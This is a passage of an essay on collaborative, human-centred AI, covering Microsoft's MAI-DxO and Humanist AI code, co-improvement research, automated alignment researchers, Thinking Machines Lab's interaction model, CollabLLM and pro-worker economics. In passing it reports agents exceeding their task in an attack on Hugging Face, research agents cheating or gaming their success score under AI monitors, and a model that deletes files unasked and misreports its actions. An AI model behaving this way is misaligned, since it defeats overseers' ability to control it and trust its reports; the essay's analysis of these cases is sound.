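The doctors compared with MAI-DxO averaged 20 per cent accuracy and the best reached 41 per cent, but Suleyman writes that human doctors "max out at about 20%". The doctors' tests cost less than half as much as those ordered by the version of MAI-DxO that reached 85.5 per cent, although he also writes that doctors need many more expensive tests. Only the version with a budget was both cheaper and more accurate than the doctors.

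The doctors worked under conditions they would not face in a hospital. They were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, although many of these cases would normally go to a specialist. They worked alone through a text chat and could not use search engines, language models or any other outside source. Nori and colleagues banned searching because the published cases, with their answers, are online. The doctors spent about 12 minutes on each case. They had no time limit, but the researchers had asked them to finish as many as they could.

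The AI figures cover all 304 cases, but the doctors saw only the 56 most recent, which the researchers had kept back while developing the system. This difference didn't inflate the AI's results, since it tended to do slightly better on the 56. The choice of cases is a larger problem, because the journal picks hard, instructive ones and none of the patients was healthy. Nori and colleagues therefore couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there, which matters a great deal in general practice.

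Even so, the gap is too wide to be explained by the rules alone. GPT-4o, which was no longer a leading model by then, beat the best of the doctors.

### Whether MAI-DxO is collaborative

MAI-DxO easily meets one of the three conditions for human-centred AI, because patients and doctors both want a correct diagnosis. It does less well on participation, because doctors helped design the system but took no part in its diagnoses, and the simulated colleagues that debate each case are all the same language model. Nori and colleagues did not test doctors using MAI-DxO, so their results cannot show whether it makes doctors better or whether a doctor would improve its diagnoses. Suleyman says he does not want AI designed to beat all humans at all tasks, but his best example is a system tested against people.

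Whether people would keep their authority depends on how hospitals used the system. A hospital could require a doctor to approve each diagnosis, but on cases this hard the doctor would have trouble knowing when to refuse. The most accurate version gets about 85 out of 100 such cases right, so a doctor who overruled it at random would reject a correct diagnosis between five and six times as often as a wrong one. Approval would be a formality unless the doctor was good at spotting the system's mistakes, perhaps by examining the patient or noticing something missing from the file.

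The results also weaken the claim that narrow systems are safer. o3 is a general model, and it got 78.6 per cent of the cases right with only a short prompt. The panel's instructions added between one and seven percentage points, though they could also cut the cost a lot, and they worked with models from several other companies. MAI-DxO is therefore a medical system mostly because of its instructions. Anyone with access to the underlying model could replace them in an afternoon, and the model would retain its knowledge of chemistry and computer security. A company could train a model limited to medicine, but this experiment doesn't show that it would perform as well.

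### Suleyman's forecast, Microsoft's models and its code of conduct

In a 2025 essay, Suleyman promised AI that will "support and grow human roles, not take them away". In 2026 he forecast that AI would soon automate most white-collar tasks. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because he can forecast a change across the industry without wanting it, and people who lose some tasks may take on others. But limiting each system to one domain would not slow this change, because separate superhuman systems for law, accounting and other professions could replace them one by one. Suleyman's limits are meant to stop a machine from escaping human control, and they offer little protection against gradual disempowerment.

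Microsoft has since released models that look much like its competitors'. TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first* reports that Suleyman announced seven of them, covering images, voice, transcription and coding, along with the company's first reasoning model. He repeated that the aim was to serve people, not replace them. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Is Exploiting Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model* treats "humanist superintelligence" as a slogan. That may be unfair, since the plan is meant to take years and a company may need general models before it can specialise them. Still, none of these products is obviously narrower or less autonomous than what other companies sell.

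The plan became more specific on 14 September 2026, when Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Under the draft, its models must accept interruption, correction and shutdown, and they may not set their own goals or extend a task beyond what somebody has authorised, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task if it can't finish it without breaking the code.

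That last rule closely fits the attack on Hugging Face, because an agent willing to fail an impossible task would have had no reason to attack anyone. But many of those agents knew they were exceeding their task, so a written rule would not have stopped them unless they had been trained to follow it. Microsoft concedes this, calling the code a "north star" and not a guarantee of how its models behave. It had not trained any model on the code when it published the draft. It planned to revise the text after six weeks of public consultation and use it from 2027.

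The company also says it will accept limits on its AI to keep it under control. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%* quotes the code's promise to build something safe "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability". Suleyman said, "We'll happily trade some autonomy for control" (Tom's Guide's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic's Claude training could have a 'disastrous impact'*). Outsiders cannot yet tell how much Microsoft would give up, because it has not lost a sale or a customer over the draft.

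The people in charge would also have unequal authority over the model. The code puts Microsoft's absolute constraints first, such as the ban on helping to make weapons capable of mass harm, followed by the policies of the business that deploys the model and then the wishes of the person using it. There are good reasons for this order, since a user might want help with a crime. But an employee whose company installs the model would have less authority over it than the employer.

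Suleyman thinks that what companies tell an AI about itself also affects whether people can control it. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether its models have moral status. Suleyman argued in an essay, covered in CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings*, that this approach trains the Claude models to believe they may be conscious and have rights, and that controlling a superhuman system with such beliefs "may well be impossible". Microsoft's code states flatly that its models are not conscious. If that is wrong, a design based on complete subordination would be much harder to defend.

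### Co-improvement

Weston and Foerster worry instead about AI that improves itself. Many AI companies hope to build it, and each success leaves people with less of the work. Early machine learning systems adjusted only their internal numbers, while people chose the data, the goal and the code. Newer models also generate some of their own training data and grade their own answers, and researchers are now trying to build systems that redesign their own architecture.

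In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose that companies instead train AI to do research *with* people. They call this co-improvement because the people should get better at research along with the AI. They call the result co-superintelligence, in which both people and AI can do things far beyond what people can do now.

They divide the core of a research project into six stages, with people and AI working together at each:

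| Stage | Joint work |
|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Set goals, find out where current AI fails, suggest directions nobody has explored |
| Building a test | Decide what would count as success, then make and refine a benchmark |
| Finding a method | Think up algorithms, architectures and training data |
| Designing experiments | Plan how to test the method, including what happens when one part is missing |
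| Running experiments | Write the code and carry out the plan |
| Analysing errors | Study the overall scores and single failures, then start again with what they learned |

They want the same cooperation in computing infrastructure, in writing up results and in turning them into products. In safety research, people and AI would together develop methods and the values a model should follow. Groups of people could use AI to organise a debate and look for agreement.

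General models already help with some of this, but Weston and Foerster regard that help as a by-product. Models became good at coding because developers built coding benchmarks and trained models to do well on them. Nobody has put comparable effort into making a model a good research partner. Making that effort is the most practical part of their proposal, and companies already know how to do everything it requires.

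Weston and Foerster base their argument that co-improvement is faster on how past breakthroughs happened. Big advances usually needed both new data and a new method. The breakthrough in image recognition, for instance, came from training a neural network called AlexNet on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that researchers had spent years assembling. Finding such combinations took people a lot of effort and many dead ends. AI and people are currently good at different things, and AI can't yet do all this research alone, so Weston and Foerster expect the two to find the next breakthrough sooner by working together.

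They think it would be safer because people could steer at every step and would understand more of what was happening. An AI left to "solve AI" by itself might pursue a version of that goal that ignored human needs. They add that some present dangers exist because models are not capable enough, as when a model fails to recognise a trick question. More capable models may well fix that, but greater capability also creates dangers, since weaker agents would not have managed the break-ins of 2026.

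Both arguments hold only for a limited time, because Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas and eventually to surpass them on every measure "by a large margin". They also expect successful co-improvement to end, like self-improvement, with a superintelligence that can improve itself. With co-improvement, they think, people will have had more chances to guide it and will have learned more on the way.

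Yet Weston and Foerster also picture a future in which people are always a necessary part of science, the economy and every kind of decision. They don't explain what would make people necessary once the machine was better at everything. Licklider faced the same difficulty in 1960, and he accepted that the partnership would end. Co-improvement is therefore a route to superhuman AI, and its main benefit would have to come before that AI arrives, through better safety methods and better public understanding of AI. For this reason, Weston and Foerster ask laboratories to publish more of their research openly, with restrictions where publication could cause harm.

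### Learning without people

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning, by contrast expect an "era of experience", in which AI learns mainly from the results of its own actions and much less from human writing and ratings.

They argue that learning from people can hold a machine back. A model that imitates human experts will struggle to discover what no expert knows, and a model that learns from human ratings will avoid good ideas that the raters fail to recognise. The standard example is AlphaZero, which became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn about the physical world in a similar way, by designing and running their own experiments in fields such as medicine and materials science.

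As Weston and Foerster point out, Silver and Sutton admit that this leaves people "fewer opportunities" to intervene and so requires a great deal of trust. Silver and Sutton accept this because they think the discoveries will be worth it.

The two sides disagree partly about how much research can be checked without human judgement. In Go, the rules determine who won, so a machine can correct itself millions of times without asking anybody. Some research is similar, such as a proof that a computer can check. But researchers often have to decide whether a question is worth asking or whether a result means anything, and no rule settles that. People will probably speed research up most where it depends on that kind of judgement.

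### Evidence on AI doing AI research

Several experiments in 2026 tested how far AI research still depends on people. The most striking result before August came from weak-to-strong training, in which researchers try to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and improved on the results. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents scored 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, where a score of 1 would mean that the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. They did much better than a method that people had tuned.

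In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents a broader assignment. Each team of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, had up to 48 hours to reduce one fault, such as deception, flattery or inventing facts, in a small open model. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor checked the code for cheating. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their results on a forum and tried again.

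The agents' methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to larger models and to a test the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On deception, it closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for the human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

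The comparison was very uneven. Each person submitted an idea without being able to try it out, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the highest of 150 noisy scores exaggerates how good a method is. Chen and colleagues say themselves that the comparison isn't direct. But an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher cost them $150, so being able to make 150 attempts is a real advantage of using AI.

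In a part of the experiment more relevant to co-improvement, the team compared 30 new runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference to the final scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

That counts against "faster together", but only for one narrow form of cooperation. The agents got a single suggestion at the start, which they could drop after giving it a fair try. Nobody discussed results with them or redirected their work. Beforehand, people had chosen the faults, built and checked the tests, set the rules, and written the research that every agent read. In Weston and Foerster's stages, people chose the problem and built the test, and the agents did the rest. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour, with people refining the agents' best methods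 afterwards.

The team also tried something close to self-improvement by having Claude Sonnet 5 correct the same ten faults in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the unfinished model's score on a behavioural test to 65 per cent. The finished model, after all of Anthropic's own training, scores 72 per cent. The test covered only those faults, so it doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could have made Opus 4.8 safe in general.

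### Where human judgement still counts

All of these tasks had a score that the agents could try to raise. AI does much worse when a task requires judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The correct answers came from experienced researchers, who judged the proposals separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. On the 92 pairs of proposals in the final test, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, and almost all the other models did about as well as chance. *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time.

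The models that scored near chance included Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each score could be about ten points too high or too low, so the test can't reliably rank the models. But a model may be very useful for AI research without sharing experts' views on which safety research is worth doing. This matters more as models take on more of the research. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first released model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

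The human advantage is less solid than the two percentages suggest. The researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time before their discussions. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs of proposals on which people felt confident and had given clearly different scores, which removed the cases where experts were likely to disagree. On the forum LessWrong, one of the creators of *TASTE* accepted that it would be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. Another commenter calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. If anything, the experiment is better evidence for people working together than for human intuition.

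*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests a different kind of judgement. Six models read research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers published in 2026. The models usually found the topics and methods that a field would take up, but rarely the specific approach. Experts who compared the proposals with the real papers, without knowing which was which, thought the AI's were less likely to succeed. They gave the lowest marks to the proposals that no human paper resembled, which suggests that the models didn't differ from the field because they had better ideas.

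Ross King, who built a robot that made its own discoveries in yeast genetics, takes a similar view. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), he writes that people are still better than machines at finding questions that are important rather than just easy to answer. He doesn't expect this to last, and wants machines to make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050.

Weston and Foerster are probably right that people still speed up the parts of research that nobody knows how to score, but this probably isn't true of the parts that a computer can score. Their claim about safety has a similar limit, because a person supervising the work may not see what is wrong with it. Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to catch agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a researcher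 who knew the task well but still missed that an AI worker had spent part of its time gaming the measure of success.

How long people would stay involved also depends on whether they speed up research. If they do, competition gives companies a reason to keep them. If they slow it down, a company has to accept a disadvantage to keep them, as Suleyman says Microsoft will. The evidence so far suggests that companies could do without people first in work with clear scores, which includes much of the work of making AI more capable. Many questions in safety research have no such score, as Baig and colleagues point out. Chen and colleagues add that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get and the harder faults may appear only when agents work for days. A company that removed people wherever they slowed it down could therefore end up with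 AI whose abilities had grown much faster than anyone's understanding of how to control it.

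## Models designed for working together

When people slow an AI system down, the system's design may be the cause. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in 2025, bases much of its research on this idea. *Interaction Models*, which the company published in May 2026, claims that people are dropping out of work that still needs them because "the interface has no room for them". A typical chatbot takes in nothing while its user is typing, and nothing new while it is answering. The company compares this to settling a serious disagreement by email.

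As evidence, it quotes the documentation of a leading model. The model's developer had found that its coding ability showed better in long runs without a person, and that the benefits were less clear when people worked with it at the keyboard, partly because some of them thought it too slow. This fits the company's explanation, since developers who train and test models to work alone will tend to get models that are good at working alone. But the model may also have needed little help, which would weaken the company's case.

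### Delegating and steering

A person can delegate a task to an agent and check the result at the end, or steer the agent by staying and correcting its work as it proceeds. Suppose a manager asks an agent to spend an hour analysing why customers are leaving, and five minutes in, the agent decides to count everyone who has paused a subscription as having left. A manager who was steering could correct this immediately, while one who had delegated the task would discover it at the end, if at all, and the agent would have to redo 55 minutes of work.

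A manager who steers an agent has to spend as long on the task as the agent does. One person can delegate to twenty agents but can probably steer only one or two. Steering is therefore most useful when mistakes are likely and serious, or when people don't know quite what they want until they see some of it. It would also help against misaligned agents that go beyond their task, provided someone is watching those agents.

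*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats an agent's autonomy as a design choice, separate from its capability. It defines five levels of increasing autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A user who delegates a task usually becomes an approver or observer. On this view, developers could design even a very capable agent to collaborate with its user.

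Adding a person to a system designed to work alone does not make it a good collaborator. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) argues that tools that fail to automate a task also make bad collaborators, because they interfere with human expertise and can undermine it. A system designed to make expertise unnecessary may still need an expert to prevent a catastrophe, which puts that expert in much the same position as Licklider's control-room operators.

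### A model that listens while it speaks

Most commercial voice systems put a separate program in front of the language model to guess when the speaker has finished. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* explains that the language model then receives the finished utterance and generates a complete reply. The turn-detection program is far less able to interpret speech than the model is, so users can't ask the system to interrupt them whenever they say something wrong.

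Thinking Machines Lab removed the separate program and trained a model from scratch to handle the timing itself. It works as follows:

1. The system cuts incoming sound, video and text into pieces 200 milliseconds long, so the model gets a new piece five times a second.
2. The model alternates between processing a piece of input and generating 200 milliseconds of output. While the user is talking, the output is mostly silence, as the blogger Sean Goedecke explains, but the model can decide to speak.
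3. If a request needs longer reasoning, a web search or other software, this fast model passes it to a slower model in the background. It sends the whole conversation, so the background model knows the context.
4. The fast model goes on listening and talking. As results arrive, it brings them into the conversation at a moment that suits what the user is doing.

The model can therefore translate while somebody is still speaking, or watch a programmer's screen and point out a bug as it appears. Goedecke notes that two-way audio models, such as Moshi, already worked in small steps like these. According to Thinking Machines Lab, those models were smaller, and their developers focused more on speed than intelligence.

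The new model, TML-Interaction-Small, has 276 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses 12 billion of them at a time. The company has larger models, but they are still too slow for this kind of conversation. It expects interaction to improve as models grow. For now, the need for speed limits how intelligent the live model can be, and the user in effect delegates harder thinking to the background model. The company treats steering long tasks as an open problem. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) offered $100,000 grants for research on topics that included how people could get live updates from a working agent and redirect it.

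The company compared its model with six versions of real-time models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. These are some of the results:

| What the test measures | Interaction model | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying (lower is better) | 0.40 seconds | 0.57 seconds (Gemini) |
| Handling interruptions and background speech | 77.8 | 54.3 (Gemini) |
| Spoken tasks that need software tools, right first time | 68.0%, with the background model | 58.0% (GPT-realtime-2.0) |
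| Following instructions over a spoken conversation | 43.4% | 48.5% (GPT-realtime-2.0) |
| Spoken reasoning problems | 75.7% alone, 96.5% with the background model | 96.6% (GPT-realtime-2.0 and Gemini) |
| Questions about live video | 54.0% | 59.0% (Qwen) |
| Following written instructions | 89.7% | 95.2% (GPT-realtime-2.0) |

The model was clearly better at timing. Rivals did better on several tests of answer quality, especially when they had time to reason. Five of the six also beat it on questions about live video. The Decoder suggests that the model's light image processing, which saves time, could make it worse at picking up fine details such as text.

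Thinking Machines Lab also devised or adapted tests for abilities that it thought existing benchmarks missed. In one, the model watches a video of someone exercising and must count the repetitions aloud. The other models the lab tested either stayed silent or gave wrong answers. This is a real difference in ability, although the company chose tests that suited its own design.

All these benchmarks measure whether a model speaks at the right moment and gives the right answer, but not whether a person and the model produce better work together. The test of interruptions, for example, uses recorded voices, so it can't show whether a well-timed interruption would break the concentration of someone trying to work.

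### Local knowledge, and what the company has released

In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *The Future Worth Building Is Human* gave a broader reason for keeping people involved. It argues that most work depends on knowledge that people gain by doing the work and cannot easily write down. For example, a shopkeeper who rearranges the shelves uses knowledge of one shop and its customers, and that knowledge keeps changing. The company accepts that AI can advance rapidly without people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is easy to state and no relevant knowledge is hidden.

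Its example from industry is Toyota, which put expert craftsmen back on its production line in 2014 to increase craftsmanship and knowledge. Mitsuru Kawai, who led the change, said that people need knowledge and skill to teach the machine. This is a better argument for a lasting partnership than Licklider's, because it only requires people to have knowledge that the machine lacks, not to be more flexible or intelligent than it.

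Thinking Machines Lab wants organisations to own their models and retrain them on their own knowledge and values. This would give organisations more authority over the AI they use and spread power more widely than a few standard models would. The company acknowledges the danger that somebody with bad intentions could also retrain a model. It does not propose any limit on intelligence, and wants its models to compete with the best.

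Thinking Machines Lab's main releases since May have been more conventional models. *Inkling* (2026) introduced a general model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active at a time, which anyone can download and adapt. The company said it wasn't the strongest model available. In one demonstration, the staff delegated a whole task to Inkling. They asked it to turn itself into a model that never uses the letter "e", and it wrote the training program, ran it and evaluated the result.

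Inkling 2 Small followed in November. According to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, the company trained it on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks and reported that it was better at working autonomously. It doesn't accept audio, and the company says it isn't fully optimised for conversation.

The company also released a small model, Inkling 2 Mini, and warned that when used as an agent it may delete or overwrite files without asking and give an inaccurate account of what it has done, as kv.by's *Компания Thinking Machines Lab выпустила ИИ-модель Inkling 2 Mini* reports. The company advises users to make the model ask for confirmation before any step that may be irreversible.

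The company had planned to release the interaction model more widely before the end of 2026, but doesn't appear to have done so by early December. Its recent models are consistent with its mission, since it thinks machines should do the tasks they can do reliably on their own, but they suggest that a company founded to promote collaboration still feels pressure to compete on autonomous coding. The interaction model may not set the company apart for long, because the largest laboratories can build something similar, as Semafor's *Thinking Machines previews 'interaction models'* points out.

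### Rewarding the whole conversation

Thinking Machines Lab argues that a laboratory alone can't measure what people and machines accomplish together, and that each organisation has to judge this for its own work. But a laboratory can recruit people, give them a task and compare the results. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) did this in *CollabLLM* to test a training method meant to make a chatbot a better partner.

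Like Laidlaw and colleagues, they wanted to stop training from discouraging questions, so they reward a reply for how the whole conversation is likely to turn out. A second language model plays the user, with a hidden goal, such as writing a particular article. For each possible reply, the software simulates the next few turns several times, scores each outcome, and averages the scores.

The score for a conversation is approximately

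*R* = *S* + *J* − min(λ*N*, 1)

Here *S* measures how well the final result meets the user's goal, for instance whether a program passes its tests. *J* is another AI model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the conversation was. *N* is the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the size of the penalty on that text. The penalty matters because a model rewarded only for being engaging might learn to keep people talking.

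In one example, a user asked for a program that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately wrote one that also changed the text to lower case and removed common words, without being asked. The user corrected it, but the final program was still wrong. The trained model first asked what the user wanted and then wrote a correct program. An AI judge that looked only at the immediate reply rated the original model's answer higher, while the new reward scored the trained model's question much higher.

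The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and tested it with simulated users. The comparison below is with the same model when it had only been told to ask questions:

| Task | Told to ask questions | Trained with the new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Editing an article (similarity to the target text) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing code (programs that passed) | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Hard mathematics problems (correct) | 12.5% | 16.5% |

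Wu and colleagues describe this as an average improvement of 18.5 per cent, but the absolute gains are only about two to four points. The model still failed most of the coding and mathematics problems. Ratings for interactivity rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 in the editing task, which is less surprising because the training rewarded interactivity directly.

The trained model also asked some unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But it answered only 72 per cent of the clear questions directly, while GPT-4o answered 96 per cent.

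The human study had 201 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants: the original model, the version told to ask questions, or the trained model. They exchanged at least eight rounds of messages with the assistant, then rated the document and the conversation from 1 to 10. Compared with the original model, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time spent by 10.4 per cent. Fifty-seven per cent of its users rated their document 9 or higher, compared with 39 per cent of the original model's users.

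Users' comments help explain the difference. One person complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another praised the trained model for raising things they had never thought of. The version told to ask questions kept repeating its questions, and people took longest with it. The trained model had faults too, and one user had to give it the same information twice.

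This is good evidence that a developer can train a model to be a better writing partner, and that instructions alone don't work as well. It does not show that people write better with AI, because nobody in the study wrote alone and the participants graded their own documents, so the study can't establish augmentation or synergy. It also used a model that was small even in 2025, so the method might add less to a leading model that already guesses well.

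The method resembles an assistance game, since the model has to learn a goal that only the simulated user knows. It shares the limitation that nothing keeps the user involved once their involvement stops improving the score.

### Showing the work as it happens

In October 2026 the Stanford economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan proposed a wider research programme for collaborative agents. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity. Unger and Narayanan object that the AI industry treats complete automation of human labour as the technology's natural direction, and gives too little attention to the technical problems that a partnership between people and AI would raise. They don't oppose automation in general.

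One of these problems is that people see only an agent's finished work. Unger and Narayanan want "white-box" agents, which would show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, along with drafts and other intermediate work. A person could then step in at any of these points. To build such agents, developers need records of both how people do a job and what they produce. A model trained on a thousand finished Renaissance paintings might imitate the style but could not guide a student through the stages of making one.

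Programming is the exception, because programmers have published huge collections of code that record each change. Law, medicine and many sciences have nothing comparable. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, where coding agents learned to produce only finished machine instructions, which people can hardly read. They think such agents would have replaced programmers instead of making them more capable.

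The example also shows that white-box agents will be most useful where people can test the intermediate steps themselves, such as a calculation or a quotation from a document. Source code is useful to a programmer because anyone can read, change and run it without relying on the agent's description of it. An agent's account of why it recommended a treatment is harder to check, and it may be as misleading as the written reasoning of Mythos 5.

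Unger and Narayanan also want agents to respond much faster. They write that if a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, you would at best be delegating to that person. Users currently have to choose between a chatbot that gives quick but superficial answers and an agent that is thorough but too slow for a conversation. Combining speed and thoroughness would require changing the models as well as the browsers, search systems and other software that agents use.

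Unger and Narayanan hope that faster agents would restore what psychologists call flow, the state in which people are so absorbed in an activity that they forget the time. They present this as a hypothesis. Flow depends on immediate feedback, and many programmers report that they lost flow when they moved from writing code to supervising agents, and that they now feel overloaded or burnt out. If redesigned agents could bring it back, people's enjoyment would be a reason to keep them involved even in some work that a machine could do alone.

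Speed would not be enough if people still had to hand over a task and wait, which Unger and Narayanan point out is often all that a "human in the loop" does. They want people to steer continually while the agent works, which today's coding agents allow only in a primitive form. Thinking Machines Lab's interaction model partly provides the speed they want, but it doesn't yet solve the problem of steering long tasks.

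### A start-up that wants AI to work with groups

The start-up humans& also aims to strengthen people's contribution to work instead of replacing it. Bowden (2026) reports in *New AI Startup Humans& Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation* that former researchers from Anthropic, xAI and Google founded the company, which raised $480 million from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos when it was three months old.

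The company wants a model that can help groups as well as single users. A team could use it to compare opinions, find common ground and keep track of decisions, according to Liberal.gr's *Humans&*. The model would ask questions, remember the answers and learn from long tasks with several participants. Scale Venture Partners, one of its investors, traces this approach partly to early work by the company's chief executive, Eric Zelikman, on language models that simulate users. CollabLLM used the same technique.

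On 10 September 2026 humans& released Persimmon, a model that simulates group chats, according to the jobs site Simplify. A convincing simulation could help train an assistant to work with groups, but it does not itself help a team work. Simplify gives Persimmon a score of 60.7 per cent for staying coherent over 80 turns, compared with 98.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, which is pursuing AGI.

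One test associated with Persimmon is a multi-user version of the Turing test. Brynjolfsson traced the goal of human-like AI to the original test. Imitating people may be a reasonable step towards a model that understands how groups work, but it brings the company close to the competitor model it wants to avoid. Simplify also lists impersonation and manipulation among the concerns the release could raise.

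### How collaboration can train a replacement

White-box agents need records of how people work, but a company could use the same records to build agents that replace those people. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge this, describing a "quiet gold rush" for such records and accusing Meta of studying its own employees to replace them.

Steering creates more of these records. When a lawyer stops an agent and rewrites a clause, the software can store both the mistake and the correction, and the developer can train the next version on them. After enough corrections, the agent may no longer need a lawyer for that kind of clause. CollabLLM's questions could also reduce human involvement. A model that quickly finds out what somebody wants saves them time, but it also makes it easier for them to hand over the rest of the job.

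This is often an improvement, since nobody wants to keep correcting the same mistake. The Atlantic's claim that AI cannot automate and collaborate at once applies only to a single task. An agent could take over the routine clauses and still help the lawyer prepare for a negotiation. But no training method ensures that the lawyer will have another task, or that the agent won't learn that one too. Firms also have economic reasons to prefer automation.

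Thinking Machines Lab would reply that a snapshot of people's knowledge soon goes out of date because they keep learning from their work. This is a good argument against relying on a single recording, but a weaker one against a system that watched and listened all day and could keep its records up to date. The interaction model can't do this yet because very long sessions are still a problem for it. With such a system, people would still have to decide what is worth doing, but that might take far fewer of them than the work does now.

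The company's other safeguard is ownership. A restaurant that owns its model doesn't have to give its recipes to an AI laboratory that also serves its competitors. This protects the restaurant but not necessarily the chef, because the restaurant would then own a model trained on the chef's knowledge. Whether the chef benefits will depend on pay, contracts and bargaining power, which a better interface does not change.

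## Pro-worker AI: the economists' case for collaboration

Several economists have argued for collaborative AI on the grounds that workers' bargaining power depends on how much their employers need them. Erik Brynjolfsson made this case in his 2022 essay on the "Turing Trap". If a machine imitates people, an employer can use it in place of a worker who asks for more. Income then shifts to the machine's owners, who tend to gain political influence as well. If the machine does things that people can't, the employer still needs people, and they can insist on a share of what they help to produce. Brynjolfsson called the first outcome a trap because people who have lost their bargaining power have little means of getting it back. The later argument about gradual disempowerment applies similar reasoning to citizens as well as workers.

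But an employer who needs workers may still be able to replace any one of them easily. Expertise commands high pay only if somebody needs it and few people have it. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) compare school crossing guards, who earn about $40,000 a year in the US, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000. Both jobs keep people safe, but almost any able-bodied adult can learn the first in one to three days, while the second takes years of training.

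### What makes a technology pro-worker

Acemoglu and colleagues define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five groups, mostly with examples from electrical work:

| Group | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could go either way | Ambiguous |
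| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Could go either way | Ambiguous |
| Automating | A robot installs the cables | Existing expertise becomes obsolete | No |
| Task-creating | Fibre optics and ethernet networks | Demand grows for new expertise | Yes |
| Expertise-levelling | A clip-on sensor lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen | Newcomers gain, established experts may lose | Ambiguous |

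This is a stricter test than augmentation, because a tool can make every worker more productive without raising anyone's pay. Electricians who strip cable twice as fast can finish more jobs in a week, but if customers don't want many more jobs, prices will fall and electricians may earn less.

Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish machines that save an expert's time from machines that make the expertise worthless, and they do not object to automation in general. Hollywood screenwriters, for example, welcomed word processors, which took over chores such as retyping. But they resisted AI during their long strike in 2023 because it could reduce how much studios would pay for their skill at telling stories.

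Historical evidence gives some support to the emphasis on new tasks. Automation by itself reduces workers' share of income, yet in the US that share rose over the first eight decades of the twentieth century. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this mainly to new kinds of work. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had specialities that did not exist in 1940.

The new work has not always gone to the people who needed it. After 1980, machines mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often require a degree. A technology can therefore benefit workers as a group without helping those who have just lost their jobs.

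### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

The US has about 161,000 aircraft mechanics, with median pay of $79,000. They train at an approved school or in the military, and work under supervision until they pass federal exams. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools that an airline might buy for its mechanics.

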